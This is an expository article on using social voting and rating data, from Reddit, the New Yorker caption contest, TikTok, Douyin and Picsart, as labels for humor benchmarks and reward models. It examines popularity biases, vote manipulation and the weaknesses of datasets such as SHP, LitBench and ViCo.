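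*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less. An up-vote did not change this median of 2, while a down-vote lowered it to 1. The up-vote had its largest effect among the most popular posts, raising the chance of reaching a score of 1,000 by 8% and of reaching 2,000 by 25%. Few posts score that high, and the second figure is probably based on a small number of them. Down-votes did not reduce the chance of a very high score.

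To the researchers' surprise, a vote cast after an hour affected a post nearly as much as one cast immediately. Up-votes significantly raised scores in r/AdviceAnimals, a forum for captioned stock pictures, but only down-votes had a significant effect in the image forum r/pics.

Glenski and Weninger also voted on Reddit comments at random and found the opposite asymmetry to Muchnik and colleagues. A down-vote cut the average final score by 37%, while an up-vote did not significantly raise it. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread one down-vote may have been enough to hide a comment from readers who could have corrected an unfair vote. The effects also weakened as the delay before voting grew, and an up-vote cast after an hour made no significant difference.

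These results suggest that whether a bad start has lasting effects depends heavily on how the site displays and ranks content. The 11% figure applies to Reddit's ranking system in 2013 and 2014, and a single vote could matter more or less in a personalized feed.

### Two identical posts

A simple model shows how far this process can go without any difference in quality. Suppose two identical posts, A and B, go up at the same moment, and each new vote goes to one of them with probability proportional to its current votes plus one:

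P(next vote goes to A) = (A's votes + 1) / (total votes + 2)

A and B are equally likely to get the first vote. If A gets it, A's chance of getting the second is 2/3, so A gets both with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. B also gets both with probability 1/3, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that they get one each.

The same is true after any number of votes. Take one particular order in which A gets k of n votes. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that A ends with exactly k votes is

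n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

With 99 votes, post A is as likely to finish with 3 of them as with 50 or 96. In the long run, A's share of the votes is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One post therefore has at least twice as many votes as the other in two thirds of cases, when A's share is below 1/3 or above 2/3. If every vote were an independent coin toss, a gap that large after 99 votes would occur in about 0.1% of cases.

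Statisticians call this an urn model, because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. It is an extreme case. The voters ignore the posts completely, and a single vote makes its post twice as likely as the other to get the next one. To weaken the reinforcement, replace "plus one" with "plus c" for some larger number c, which makes each vote matter less compared with the starting weight:

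| Starting weight c | Chance that the second vote follows the first | Chance of a twofold final gap | Independent votes that would vary as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 3 |
| 3 | 57% | 42% | 7 |
| 9 | 53% | 15% | 19 |
| 30 | 51% | under 1% | 61 |

The last column shows that with c = 1, A's final share varies as much between repetitions as it would if only three people had voted independently, even after thousands of votes.

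The Reddit experiment gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. Among many posts, one extra vote raises a new post's weight from c to c + 1, and its expected later votes rise by the same proportion. An 11% rise corresponds to a c of about 9, and identical posts would then have a twofold gap about 15% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 11% is an average over thousands of very different forums, and the larger effect on the chance of reaching 2,000 suggests stronger reinforcement among posts that are already popular.

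If a post's pull grew only with the square root of its votes, early leads would fade and both posts' shares of the votes would drift back towards one half. If its pull grew more than proportionally to its votes, one post would eventually get nearly all the votes.

### Luck in time-matched labels

The two cat pictures submitted 13 seconds apart may still have had different first voters. Someone who likes cats and bothers to vote may have happened to see one of them early, and on the old Reddit that vote raised a post's rank as much as being submitted hours later would have. Matching posts by submission time therefore leaves this source of noise in the labels.

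Hessel and colleagues kept only pairs in which one score was at least twice the other, but a gap this large doesn't prove that the posts differ in quality. If votes were independent, almost no pairs of equally good posts would pass this test by luck once they had a reasonable number of votes. But if early votes attract more votes, many such pairs could pass, because the process that puts a lucky post ahead also widens its lead.

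Much larger gaps are better evidence. In the extreme model, the chance that two identical posts finish at least r times apart is 2/(r + 1), so a gap of at least 80 to 1, like the one between the two cat pictures, would appear in only 2.5% of pairs. But a collection of 33,000 identical pairs would still contain about 800 such gaps.

More training pairs can make up for luck in early votes, but not for the taste of the first voters. The few people who sort a forum by newest have a disproportionate influence on the final score, and if they dislike a certain kind of picture, it will tend to lose before the larger audience sees it. Stoddard similarly argues that early down-votes in effect keep the rest of the community from voting.

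Ratings from people who cannot see one another's votes, such as those in the New Yorker caption contest, avoid this feedback.

### Quality still matters

Even so, the best posts usually do well. To test his method for estimating quality, which adjusts for where a post appeared on the page, Stoddard fitted it to the eight Music Lab worlds where people could see download counts and used it to predict downloads in the independent group. The predictions were too low by a constant factor but otherwise closely matched the real numbers. So a record distorted by popularity can still contain good information about quality if it also includes the positions.

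He then compared estimated quality with final score using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the posts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 on Hacker News, 0.75 in r/todayilearned, 0.63 in r/pics and r/videos, 0.59 in r/news and 0.54 in r/worldnews. Few mediocre articles became top hits, and few excellent ones scored low.

For r/pics, a correlation of 0.63 between quality and score would mean that the better of two randomly chosen posts had the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, if the two measures follow the usual bell-curve pattern. The percentage would be higher for pairs with large differences in quality. This still leaves a good deal of room for luck, and the correlation is only slightly above the 0.57 that Stoddard calculated for Music Lab, the standard example of unpredictable success.

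The r/pics figure may also be too high. Stoddard's full model includes a term for the influence of the score that voters can see. He left this term out for r/pics because, with it, the model implausibly estimated that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Without it, any votes that a picture gained because people saw its high score would count as quality. He also estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so a lucky run of votes can raise both the score and the quality estimate.

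His data also leave out the posts that luck may have hurt most. Only 1,500 of the about 5,000 articles posted to Hacker News during his study reached the main ranking. Posts that vanished after a vote or two left too few observations to estimate anything, and the median Reddit post in his data had 38 votes. He concludes that relative popularity is a good guide to relative quality among posts that got a reasonable amount of attention, but this doesn't imply that a post with a score of 1 is bad.

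Reposts show how often good material fails at first. Stoddard studied YouTube videos submitted to r/videos in 2012, counting a submission as popular if its score was in the top 10%. Of the videos with over a million YouTube views that became popular on r/videos, only 59% did so on their first submission. A dataset that kept only first submissions would have labelled the other 41% as unpopular.

A training pair is therefore more trustworthy when both posts received dozens of votes than when the loser received almost none, even though the second kind of pair has the larger ratio. Dropping posts with very low scores, as Hessel and colleagues did, helps for this reason, but it also removes some pictures that people really did dislike.

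### Bought and coordinated votes

If one random vote can change a post's score, people who stand to gain will try to manipulate the voting. Glenski and Weninger describe three methods. In brigading, a large group agrees to vote a post up or down. In nudging, someone asks a few friends to up-vote a post just after it appears, then lets it collect votes normally. In reverse nudging, a user down-votes similar posts or those ranked just above their own.

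Brigading is fairly easy to detect, because many votes arrive together from accounts with no other reason to be there. Sites can also catch several accounts voting from the same internet address. Nudging by a handful of real friends looks much like ordinary early interest. Under Reddit's old formula, going from one vote to six raised a post's rank as much as being posted almost ten hours later. Glenski and Weninger call nudging the most common kind of manipulation, but say it is hard to know how much of it happens. Their experiment added only one vote to each post, so it doesn't show how the effect grows with five or fifty votes.

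Deliberate votes are worse for training data than lucky ones because the people behind them care what the post contains. Advertisers vote for pictures of their products, and political groups vote for pictures that support their side. These votes therefore produce errors that more data will not remove, as do votes that come from a large following.

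## Votes collected without a feed in the New Yorker caption contest

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon with no caption and invites readers to write one. Readers submit more than 6,000 entries, and others rate them one at a time on a separate website. The site does not move popular captions up a page or show raters how others rated them.

### From entry to winner

In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions from eight years of contests. They report that the magazine's editors first filter the entries. Entries that pass go into NEXT, a crowdsourcing system that the magazine's contest page links to. According to the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Science of Funny*, a rater sees the drawing with a single caption and chooses "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", and an algorithm then picks the next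 caption. After looking at the ratings, the editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner.

If unfunny counts as 1, somewhat funny as 2 and funny as 3, a caption's score is its mean rating. Suppose 40% of raters find caption A funny, 35% somewhat funny and 25% unfunny, while the shares for caption B are 25%, 35% and 40%. Caption A then scores 2.15 and caption B scores 1.85.

### Giving promising captions more ratings

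A contest draws between 500,000 and a million ratings a week for about 7,000 captions, according to slides by Zhang and colleagues. If 700,000 ratings were divided equally, each caption would get about 100. The difference between A and B would then have a standard error of about 0.11, which is small enough to tell those two apart but too large to separate two leading captions whose true means differ by 0.05.

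NEXT therefore uses adaptive sampling, in which earlier answers determine what people see next. In a simplified version, the software works out the highest mean that each caption could plausibly have, given its n ratings so far:

upper bound = mean rating + √(6/n)

The 6 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence on this scale. The software then shows the caption with the highest upper bound. A caption with a mean of 2.15 after 1,000 ratings has an upper bound of 2.23. A newer caption with a mean of 1.90 after 20 ratings has an upper bound of 2.45, so the software shows it next. If its mean is still 1.90 after 100 ratings, its upper bound has dropped to 2.14, and the software shows the first caption again. A caption with a mean of 1.40 after 100 ratings has an upper bound of 1.64 and rarely appears again.

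NEXT's data guide, *Crowdsourcing interface*, lists two algorithms of this kind, lil'UCB for earlier contests and KL-LUCB for later ones. KL-LUCB calculates the margin more precisely because it accounts for the smaller variation in ratings when their mean is near either end of the scale. In *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing*, Tanczos, Nowak and Mankoff (2017) tested this method on resampled answers from two contests and found a marked improvement when the best caption's mean was well above the middle of the scale.

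Zhang and colleagues report that, across 365 contests, the top 5% of captions received about 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. The gap between A and B would be nearly eight standard errors with 821 ratings each and about two and a half with 85, so the order of captions in the lower half is only approximate.

Adaptive sampling somewhat resembles cumulative advantage, because a caption with good early ratings is shown more often. But extra exposure on Reddit adds votes to a total, whereas here it adds ratings to an average. If a caption's first raters were unusually generous, later ratings will bring its mean back down. If its first raters happened to dislike it, the caption appears less often, so it gets fewer later ratings to correct its mean. The main error to expect is therefore that some low means are too low. NEXT also collected non-adaptive ratings for contests 497 to 519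 and 559, and collected only non-adaptive ratings for contest 540. Researchers can use these ratings to check for the bias.

### Confounders removed and confounders left

Raters see neither who wrote a caption nor how others rated it, so they cannot favor a popular author or copy earlier ratings. All the entries for a cartoon compete in one pool, so the time of submission matters little. The data also include the number of people who rated each caption, so a mean rating estimates how people react to a caption separately from how many saw it.

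The raters are still volunteers, and most of them presumably arrive through the magazine. They like its cartoons enough to read dozens of amateur captions for one drawing. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, acknowledge that the contest covers a narrow slice of humor from one language, region and culture. (Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee also wrote the matched-pair study of Reddit with David Mimno.)

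A caption's rating also depends partly on which captions the rater saw earlier. For a cartoon of two monsters eating buildings in New York, Hessel and colleagues found 100 jokes along the lines of "tastes like chicken", and a rater who reaches the tenth has already heard the joke. Still, being typical doesn't seem to ruin a caption. *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015) compared a dozen automatic ways of finding the funniest entry, and one of the best was to choose captions whose words were central among all the submissions. An obvious joke may appeal to writers and raters for the same reason. Neither result isolates the effect of repetition, but NEXT publishes each user's responses, which could help researchers test whether ratings fall as raters see more similar jokes.

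### Matching, ranking and explaining

Hessel and colleagues used 704 cartoons from 14 years of contests to build three tests. The matching test gives a model a cartoon and five high-quality captions, and the model must pick the one written for it. Each caption appears once as the right answer and four times as a wrong one, so a model that ignores the cartoon can do no better than chance.

The ranking test gives the model two captions for the same cartoon. The better one is either an editors' finalist or one of the crowd's top five. The other is an "okay" caption, taken from the middle third of the ratings in contests that have them. The researchers matched the two captions for length, punctuation and the quality score a text-only model gave them, and checked that they contained different jokes. This prevents a model from scoring well just by picking short captions.

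For the explanation test, one author explained 651 jokes in an average of 60 words each. Crowdworkers then compared these explanations with ones written by models, without knowing which was which.

Some models received the cartoon, and others received a description written by a person. Accuracy on the first two tests, in percent, was as follows.

| Who or what chose | Matching | Ranking, crowd's picks | Ranking, editors' picks |
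|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Model trained on captions only | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| CLIP, trained on cartoons and captions | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3, trained on descriptions and captions | 75.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4, given a description and five examples | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| People looking at the cartoon | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

In the explanation test, the crowdworkers preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The differences between the two ranking columns are still useful because they come from the data as much as from the models.

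### Crowd against editors

People agreed with the crowd's picks 83.7% of the time but with the editors' picks 64.6% of the time. A model that had never seen the cartoon did as well on the editors' picks as people who had seen it. This may be because editors prefer a house style that shows in the wording.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers built the pairs. In a crowd pair, ratings determined both the winner and the loser, and the winner was rated clearly higher. In an editors' pair, the crowd may have preferred the loser. The first 507 contests have no crowd ratings, so the researchers used a text-only model to discard the worst quarter of those entries, and a very good caption could still end up as the "okay" one. The human figures are also rough, because they come from three people who gave 595 answers across the matching and ranking tests.

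Editors see the crowd's ratings before they choose, so they usually know when they are passing over a popular caption. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the finalists with 20 captions per contest that the crowd had rated highly but the editors had not picked. It measured how often a model scored a random finalist above a random rejected caption, where guessing gives 0.5. The model first scored 0.996, but it was relying on differences in formatting. From the caption text alone, it scored 0.730. Even among captions the crowd enjoyed, then, the wording helps predict what the editors will choose.

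This is awkward for a benchmark that must name one winner, especially when people reuse it and the meaning of "winner" changes. *Anamnesis* (2026), which describes a platform for simulating survey respondents, uses the ranking test and describes the test's labels as showing which caption won the contest. A prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) tells the model that one of two captions was selected as a winner, then asks which one people found funnier. In the original data, the "winner" may be a finalist that lost the readers' vote, or a crowd favorite that the editors rejected. A model that correctly predicts the crowd's taste can therefore lose points on pairs where the editors chose the winner.

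A single label also doesn't show how divided the audience was. If one random person rates caption A and another rates caption B, A gets the higher rating 44% of the time, B does 24% of the time, and the rest are ties. The benchmark records only that A won. A reader who prefers B has not misunderstood the joke, and Hessel and colleagues warn that editors' selections are not the truth about what is funny. They report accuracy on crowd and editor picks separately, which avoids part of the problem. The rating data would also allow a harder test, in which a model predicts what share of people chose each of the three answers.

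### Training models to write captions

Zhang and colleagues used the ratings to train and test caption-writing models. In one of their evaluations, GPT-4 or a person compares ten captions by a model with ten by humans for the same cartoon and picks the funnier group. Comparing groups reduces the influence of one unusually funny caption.

One example in the paper is a cartoon about aliens at a shopping mall. A human caption from the top ten was "Oh sure, now you look at a map", which turns the aliens into a couple having a familiar argument. GPT-4o wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions", which is a reasonable joke about the picture but adds no second meaning.

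The size of the gap depended heavily on the judge. Crowdworkers from the research site Prolific preferred Claude 3 Opus's captions to top-ten human captions 34% of the time, while a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor preferred the model's captions 1.6% of the time. The contest's usual volunteers may also have judged differently from the Prolific workers.

The researchers also tried three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example captions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the caption-writing model to raise a reward model's score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on preferred and rejected captions without a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO have clear limitations for creative work like this. In one experiment, overoptimization raised the reward while the captions' win rate fell. The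 ratings were collected without a feed, author names or visible vote totals, so removing those confounders is not enough to prevent overoptimization.

*On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) presents a newer method that generates captions by setting up a conflict between two ways of reading a scene. Twelve people rated its captions 3.51 out of 5 on average for cartoons from the *Humor in AI* data, compared with 3.11 for the next-best method. For cartoons from the earlier benchmark, the figures were 3.38 and 2.47. Both comparisons were with six other automatic methods, so they do not show whether the gap to the best human captions has closed.

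### Knowing the picture or knowing the audience

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigated why models still ranked captions badly. The study used 379 cartoons, kept 100 for testing, and paired captions the crowd ranked 1 to 10 with captions ranked 1000 to 1009. Models received a written description of each cartoon instead of the image.

Nearly a quarter of the machine-written descriptions contained errors. One described two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal, as a turtle and a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding joke explanations written by o1-preview, a reasoning model, raised it to 76%. Instructions to answer as various kinds of *New Yorker* reader made little difference. Fine-tuning on the crowd's preferences brought accuracy to 82.4%.

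Most of the improvement therefore came from learning this crowd's taste. A humor expert judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke, yet GPT-4o still often chose the wrong caption when given those explanations. Knowing why a caption is meant to be funny is not enough to predict how much these readers will like it.

The picture may still matter even though better descriptions raised accuracy by only three points. If that whole gain came from the cartoons with faulty descriptions, accuracy on those cartoons rose by about 13 points. After fine-tuning, the corrections added only 1.1 points, or less than 5 on the affected cartoons. The fine-tuned model may have relied more on the wording of the captions, but with 100 test cartoons, a difference this small could be chance.

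A caption's wording alone can carry a good deal of information about how funny people find it. Shahaf, Horvitz and Mankoff (2015), in *Inside Jokes*, found significant differences in language between funnier and less funny captions for the same cartoon. Zhou and colleagues drew captions at random from each range of ranks, whereas Hessel and colleagues matched theirs for length and punctuation, so Zhou and colleagues' 82.4% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's earlier 73.3%. Zhou and colleagues' claim to have matched world-renowned experts also calls for caution, because elsewhere in the paper they cite 90% as expert performance.

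In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tried to make models use the picture. They trained models of three sizes on writing about caption craft, then on step-by-step analyses of what is odd in a cartoon and how a caption resolves it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with rewards for choosing the right caption, following the required format, mentioning important visual details and reasoning in a good style. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 76.1% on the original ranking test, higher than any other model they tested, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini from 2025.

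Vural and colleagues say this beats non-expert humans. The original human estimates were 83.7% on the crowd's picks and 64.6% on the editors', so the claim depends on the mix of the two kinds of pair. The model's written reasoning is not independent evidence of understanding. The model earned rewards for visual detail and style only after picking the right caption. When the description of a cartoon in the training examples did not fully support the correct caption, the researchers adjusted the prompt to make the analysis fit that caption.

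Harder ranking tests measure finer differences in taste but do not settle this question. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) requires a model to find the one top-ten caption among captions ranked 1000 to 1009. If there are ten lower-ranked captions, a model that picks the better caption in 70% of pairwise comparisons, about the level of GPT-4 Turbo, would succeed about a quarter of the time under the usual bell-curve assumptions.

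*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tests whether a model understands a joke without requiring it to judge how good the caption is. The model reads a description of the cartoon and a caption, then explains the joke in under 200 words. A second model checks whether the explanation includes a specific element that the joke depends on. Because the first model reads a description, the test doesn't measure whether it can see the cartoon. The matching test measures both abilities when the model receives the image.

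High ranking accuracy is therefore mainly evidence that a model can predict what this audience likes. To test whether it also uses the picture, researchers could hide the cartoon or swap it for another and measure how far accuracy falls. In the original tests, CLIP was given the cartoon as well as the captions, but did slightly worse at identifying the crowd's picks than another model given only the captions.

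Someone building a reward model may want exactly this knowledge of an audience. Spangher and colleagues found that in all seven fields they studied, including humor, models trained on examples of people's preferences predicted those preferences better than models using written criteria. A model may be able to learn some of a crowd's tastes only from the crowd's choices, and what it learns from *New Yorker* raters may be of little help in predicting votes on r/aww.

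## Likes on video comments as a reward for comment writing

In the caption contest, raters judge one caption at a time, and the data include how many people rated it. A comment under a TikTok video shows only its total likes, and the site's ranking affects how many people see the comment. *ViCo* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used these likes to train a model that takes a video and writes a comment on it.

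One dataset contains 20,000 TikTok videos in 15 categories, such as travel and babies, with 3 million comments and the number of likes on each. Under a video of a man talking to some children, "Those smiles are worth everything!" got 19,899 likes and "Aww this is so cute" got 89. The first comment mentions a detail in the video, the smiles, while the second would fit thousands of other videos.

On average, though, later comments received fewer likes. Sun and colleagues attribute this to exposure, since people tend to vote for comments near the top and posting time strongly affects which comments appear there. The decline alone doesn't prove this, because the keenest fans might both comment first and write the best comments.

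Evidence from Reddit supports the exposure explanation. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the earliest comments on mental-health forums were of lower quality but tended to receive more upvotes. Their lead in upvotes was larger than in a simulation that accounted for their longer time on the page. This is likely because voters concentrate on the highest-ranked comments, which tend to be early ones.

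### The later-and-higher rule

Sun and colleagues therefore kept a pair of comments on the same video only if the later comment had more likes. They labelled that comment as preferred.

Suppose 10,000 people see an early comment and 2% of them like it, so it gets 200 likes. The table shows the result of comparing it with each of four possible later comments under the rule.

| Views of the later comment | Share who like it | Likes | Result |
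|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | Dropped, although the later comment is better |
| 2,000 | 12% | 240 | Kept, with the right label |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | Dropped, although the early comment really is better |
| 15,000 | 1.5% | 225 | Kept, with the wrong label |

In the first three rows, the later comment gets a fifth of the early comment's views, so it needs more than five times the early comment's rate, or above 10%, to overtake it.

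In general, the rule keeps a pair if

later views × later rate > earlier views × earlier rate

A later comment with no more views than an earlier one can get more likes only if it gets more likes per view. So if later comments are always seen less, every pair the rule keeps has the right label, apart from chance differences in who reacted.

This rule discards most of the possible pairs. Sun and colleagues ended up with 988,000 pairs from 8,500 videos, or about 116 per video, while a video with the dataset's average of 150 comments has 11,175 possible pairs. Ties between comments with no likes probably explain much of the difference. The rule also sets no minimum gap in likes, so a later comment with three likes ranks above an earlier one with two, and a single stray like can decide the label.

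A less obvious problem is that the preferred comment in a ViCo pair is always the later one. Hessel and colleagues paired Reddit posts of almost the same age, so posting time did not help predict the winner. ViCo's reward model is not given posting times, but it may learn from wording that reveals them. People write "First!" only when a video is new, so that comment would lose nearly every pair it appears in, however many likes it gets. A comment that mentions how famous the video has become would tend to win.

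### When later comments get more views

The last row of the table violates the rule's assumption, and a site's ranking can easily produce such cases. If a site lists the newest comments first and a video goes viral a week after upload, comments posted at that point start at the top, in front of the largest audience, while the oldest comments are far down the page.

Reddit's default order for comments, "best", has a similar effect. Glenski and Weninger describe it as sorting comments by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes, so a late comment with few downvotes can rank above an older one with more upvotes. Replies are sorted only against other replies to the same comment, and their visibility also depends on how high that comment ranks. A late reply to the top comment may therefore get more views than an early comment near the bottom.

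These exceptions matter more than their number suggests. Late comments that the ranking has placed above older rivals are especially likely to have more likes, so they make up a larger share of the kept pairs than of all late comments. Likes and posting times alone cannot show how often this happens, but repeated snapshots of the page would, like those Stoddard took of Reddit and Hacker News.

### Training the comment writer

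ViCo's reward model combines a large language model with a vision model that processes 12 frames of the video. Sun and colleagues trained it on their pairs with the usual pairwise loss, then asked annotators to pick the more engaging comment in each of 500 pairs from 100 videos. The model chose the same comment as the annotators in 80.4% of pairs. A version trained without the later-and-higher rule did so in only 54.3%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing in a sample of this size.

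This is the best evidence that the rule works, because the annotators did not rely on likes. The low second figure also suggests that the errors in raw likes were not random. If early comments have their own typical wording, a model trained on raw likes will learn to favour it. However, the paper also uses "comparison pairs" to mean pairs built with the rule. If the 500 test pairs were built that way, they were probably easier than ordinary pairs and favoured the model trained with the rule.

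Sun and colleagues first trained the comment-writing model to imitate real comments. Most of these are phrases like "so cute" and "wow", and a model trained on a random sample of them produced little else. They therefore scored each comment's uniqueness by comparing it with the most similar comments on ten similar videos. Early in training, the researchers were more than twice as likely to sample the most generic comments as the most distinctive ones, and they gradually reversed this preference.

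In the reinforcement learning stage, the comment model generated several comments for a video, the reward model scored them, and the PPO algorithm adjusted the comment model to make high-scoring comments more likely. A penalty discouraged large departures from the original comment model.

The average reward rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but this is weak evidence of improvement by itself because the same reward model had guided the training. The user study is more informative. Annotators compared groups of comments on 100 videos and preferred the final model's comments to those from the version without reinforcement learning 81.7% of the time. They preferred the final model's comments to those from GIT-2, a video-captioning model fine-tuned on the same comments, 84% of the time. The comments also became more varied, with the number of distinct two-word sequences rising from 110,000 to 242,000.

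So the reward and people's preferences rose together, and this amount of training did not cause harmful overoptimization. But GIT-2 was a weak baseline that often wrote just "wow" or "nice". The study did not compare ViCo's comments with the most popular human ones, and we can't tell from annotators' choices how many likes the comments would get on TikTok.

### The same rule for answers and stories

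Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues had already applied the rule to text in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, known as SHP. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. In each pair, both comments answer the same post, and the preferred one came later but has the higher score. (One line of the dataset's description states the rule backwards, but the introduction and the data fields make the intended order clear.)

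SHP compares only comments made directly on the post, which avoids the problem of late replies to a popular comment. It also leaves out comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. Each comment must have a score of at least 2, and each post at least 10. A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

A language model fine-tuned on all 18 forums picked the preferred comment 72–73% of the time, and between 65% and 80% on individual forums. A model trained on one forum predicts poorly on an unrelated one, such as when a model trained on cooking answers judges advice about cars. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that training on fewer pairs with larger score gaps could help. On the cooking forum, a model was more accurate, even on many of the closer pairs, when it was trained only on pairs where one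 score was at least twice the other, with at most five pairs per post.

SHP's labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently, because Reddit users can see the scores and a high score attracts more votes. SHP prefers a comment only if it was posted later and scored higher, which corrects for a late start but not for this influence. The preferred answer is also not necessarily the more factual one, which matters a good deal for legal advice.

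*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applied SHP's rule to short stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction from a suggested idea. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the upvote counts of the two stories in a pair had to differ by at least 25%.

In 65% of the pairs that met these conditions, the preferred story was the longer one. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 training pairs and a separate test set of 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards. The rule may have caused some of the imbalance, because longer stories take longer to write and so tend to be posted later. If so, the correction for exposure introduced a new length bias that the model could learn directly from the text.

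To test these choices, Fein and colleagues trained a small reward model on less carefully filtered data. Its accuracy levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time, and at 70% with more than a million pairs that followed the timing rule but had no correction for length. In the second case, the model usually preferred the longer story. The carefully filtered data gave better results with far fewer pairs, and the best model trained on it reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model they tested as a judge, reached 73%.

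These comparisons favour the rule because the researchers also used it to build the test set. For a more independent check, they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories the reward model ranked highest and lowest. People chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance here. The reward model had therefore learned something that applied beyond Reddit, but the gap is small for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-ranked of 64 stories.

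Spangher and colleagues, using the same forum, kept stories regardless of order and adjusted for up to 70 variables that predict upvotes without measuring quality. Before the adjustment, their model scored a random popular story above a random unpopular one 79% of the time. They estimate that this would fall no lower than about 73%, however many such variables they adjusted for. By that estimate, roughly four fifths of the model's advantage over guessing would remain.

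LitBench is still in use. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models using human-written critiques, includes LitBench's training pairs in its training data and LitBench's test pairs in its evaluation.

### Adding other measures of quality

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *HOTVCOM*, argue that likes alone do not capture how engaging a comment is. They collected about 94,000 videos and 137 million comments from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, and gave each comment a combined score:

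score = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × creativity + w₄ × engagement

Informativeness depends on the comment's length and variety of wording, and relevance on how well it matches the video's captions. To measure creativity, ChatGPT counts trending terms and rhetorical devices such as metaphors. Engagement combines likes and replies but doesn't account for posting time. The median comment in these data has one like and no replies, while the mean is about 210 likes, so the engagement score provides little information about most comments.

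The other three measures can be calculated even for a comment that nobody has seen, but it is easy to score well on them without writing a better comment. In one example, the trained model wrote "The French crepes are very delicious", and a rewriting step then changed this to "The French crepes are delicious food and like an artistic creation." The added simile should raise the creativity score, but few viewers are likely to prefer the new version.

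The published formulas also do not match their descriptions. The measure of varied wording divides the total number of two-word sequences by the number of distinct ones, so repetition raises the score instead of lowering it. In the creativity formula, the term for rhetorical devices is about 0.73 for a comment that has none, although according to the text the constants were chosen to make it about 0.1.

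Engagement still has the largest influence on the reward used in training. The basic reward comes from annotators' judgements of how engaging a comment is. The other three measures are added to it, each weighted in proportion to its correlation with engagement. If the correlations were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A quality that people value but do not reward with likes would get almost no weight.

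On 1,000 English TikTok videos, volunteers' engagement ratings averaged 71.8 out of 100 for Chen and colleagues' system and 63.5 for ViCo. The new system also used GPT-4 to help rewrite its comments, so this difference does not show that the combined reward is better. On the Chinese data, removing the rewriting step lowered the engagement rating from 88.3 to 54.5, while removing reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.2.

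*HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles posting time differently. Its popular examples are among the 15 most-liked comments on a video or article and must also pass a minimum number of likes. Its unpopular examples have at most 10 likes but were posted on the same day as the video or article, so they had plenty of time to collect more. However, the popular examples may be early too, and most first-day comments on a busy video may never have reached many viewers.

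A model trained on these labels distinguished popular from unpopular comments with 82.6% accuracy, helped by the large gap between the two groups. Wu and colleagues use it to score machine-written comments, alongside a second score from a language model that simulates different kinds of users. They stress that popularity depends on the platform and the audience as well as on the comment. Both scores are predictions, so a comment-writing model could raise them without earning more likes from real viewers.

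## Reuse counts on Picsart as a reward for image generators

Picsart logs how often people view its members' images. Its research team had access to those logs, unlike outsiders who collect likes from TikTok or Reddit. Isajanyan and colleagues used the logs to build Social Reward, a reward model for text-to-image models that learns from remixes, which are images that members make by editing one another's work.

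Several of Picsart's own image generators made the images from prompts that members typed, such as "princess crown". Each training example consists of one prompt, one popular image and one unpopular image.

### Choosing popular and unpopular images

The researchers ranked generated images by how often other members had remixed them over ten months, and labelled the top 1% as popular. They also counted an image as popular if any of 174 influencers had remixed it. Picsart treats people as influencers if they have enough followers, post often and attract many remixes themselves.

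The unpopular images came from the same prompts and had no remixes. Most generated images are never remixed, often because hardly anyone has seen them, so the researchers also required a minimum number of views. To set this minimum, they counted the views each remixed image from these prompts had received before its first remix, then took the 99th percentile of those counts.

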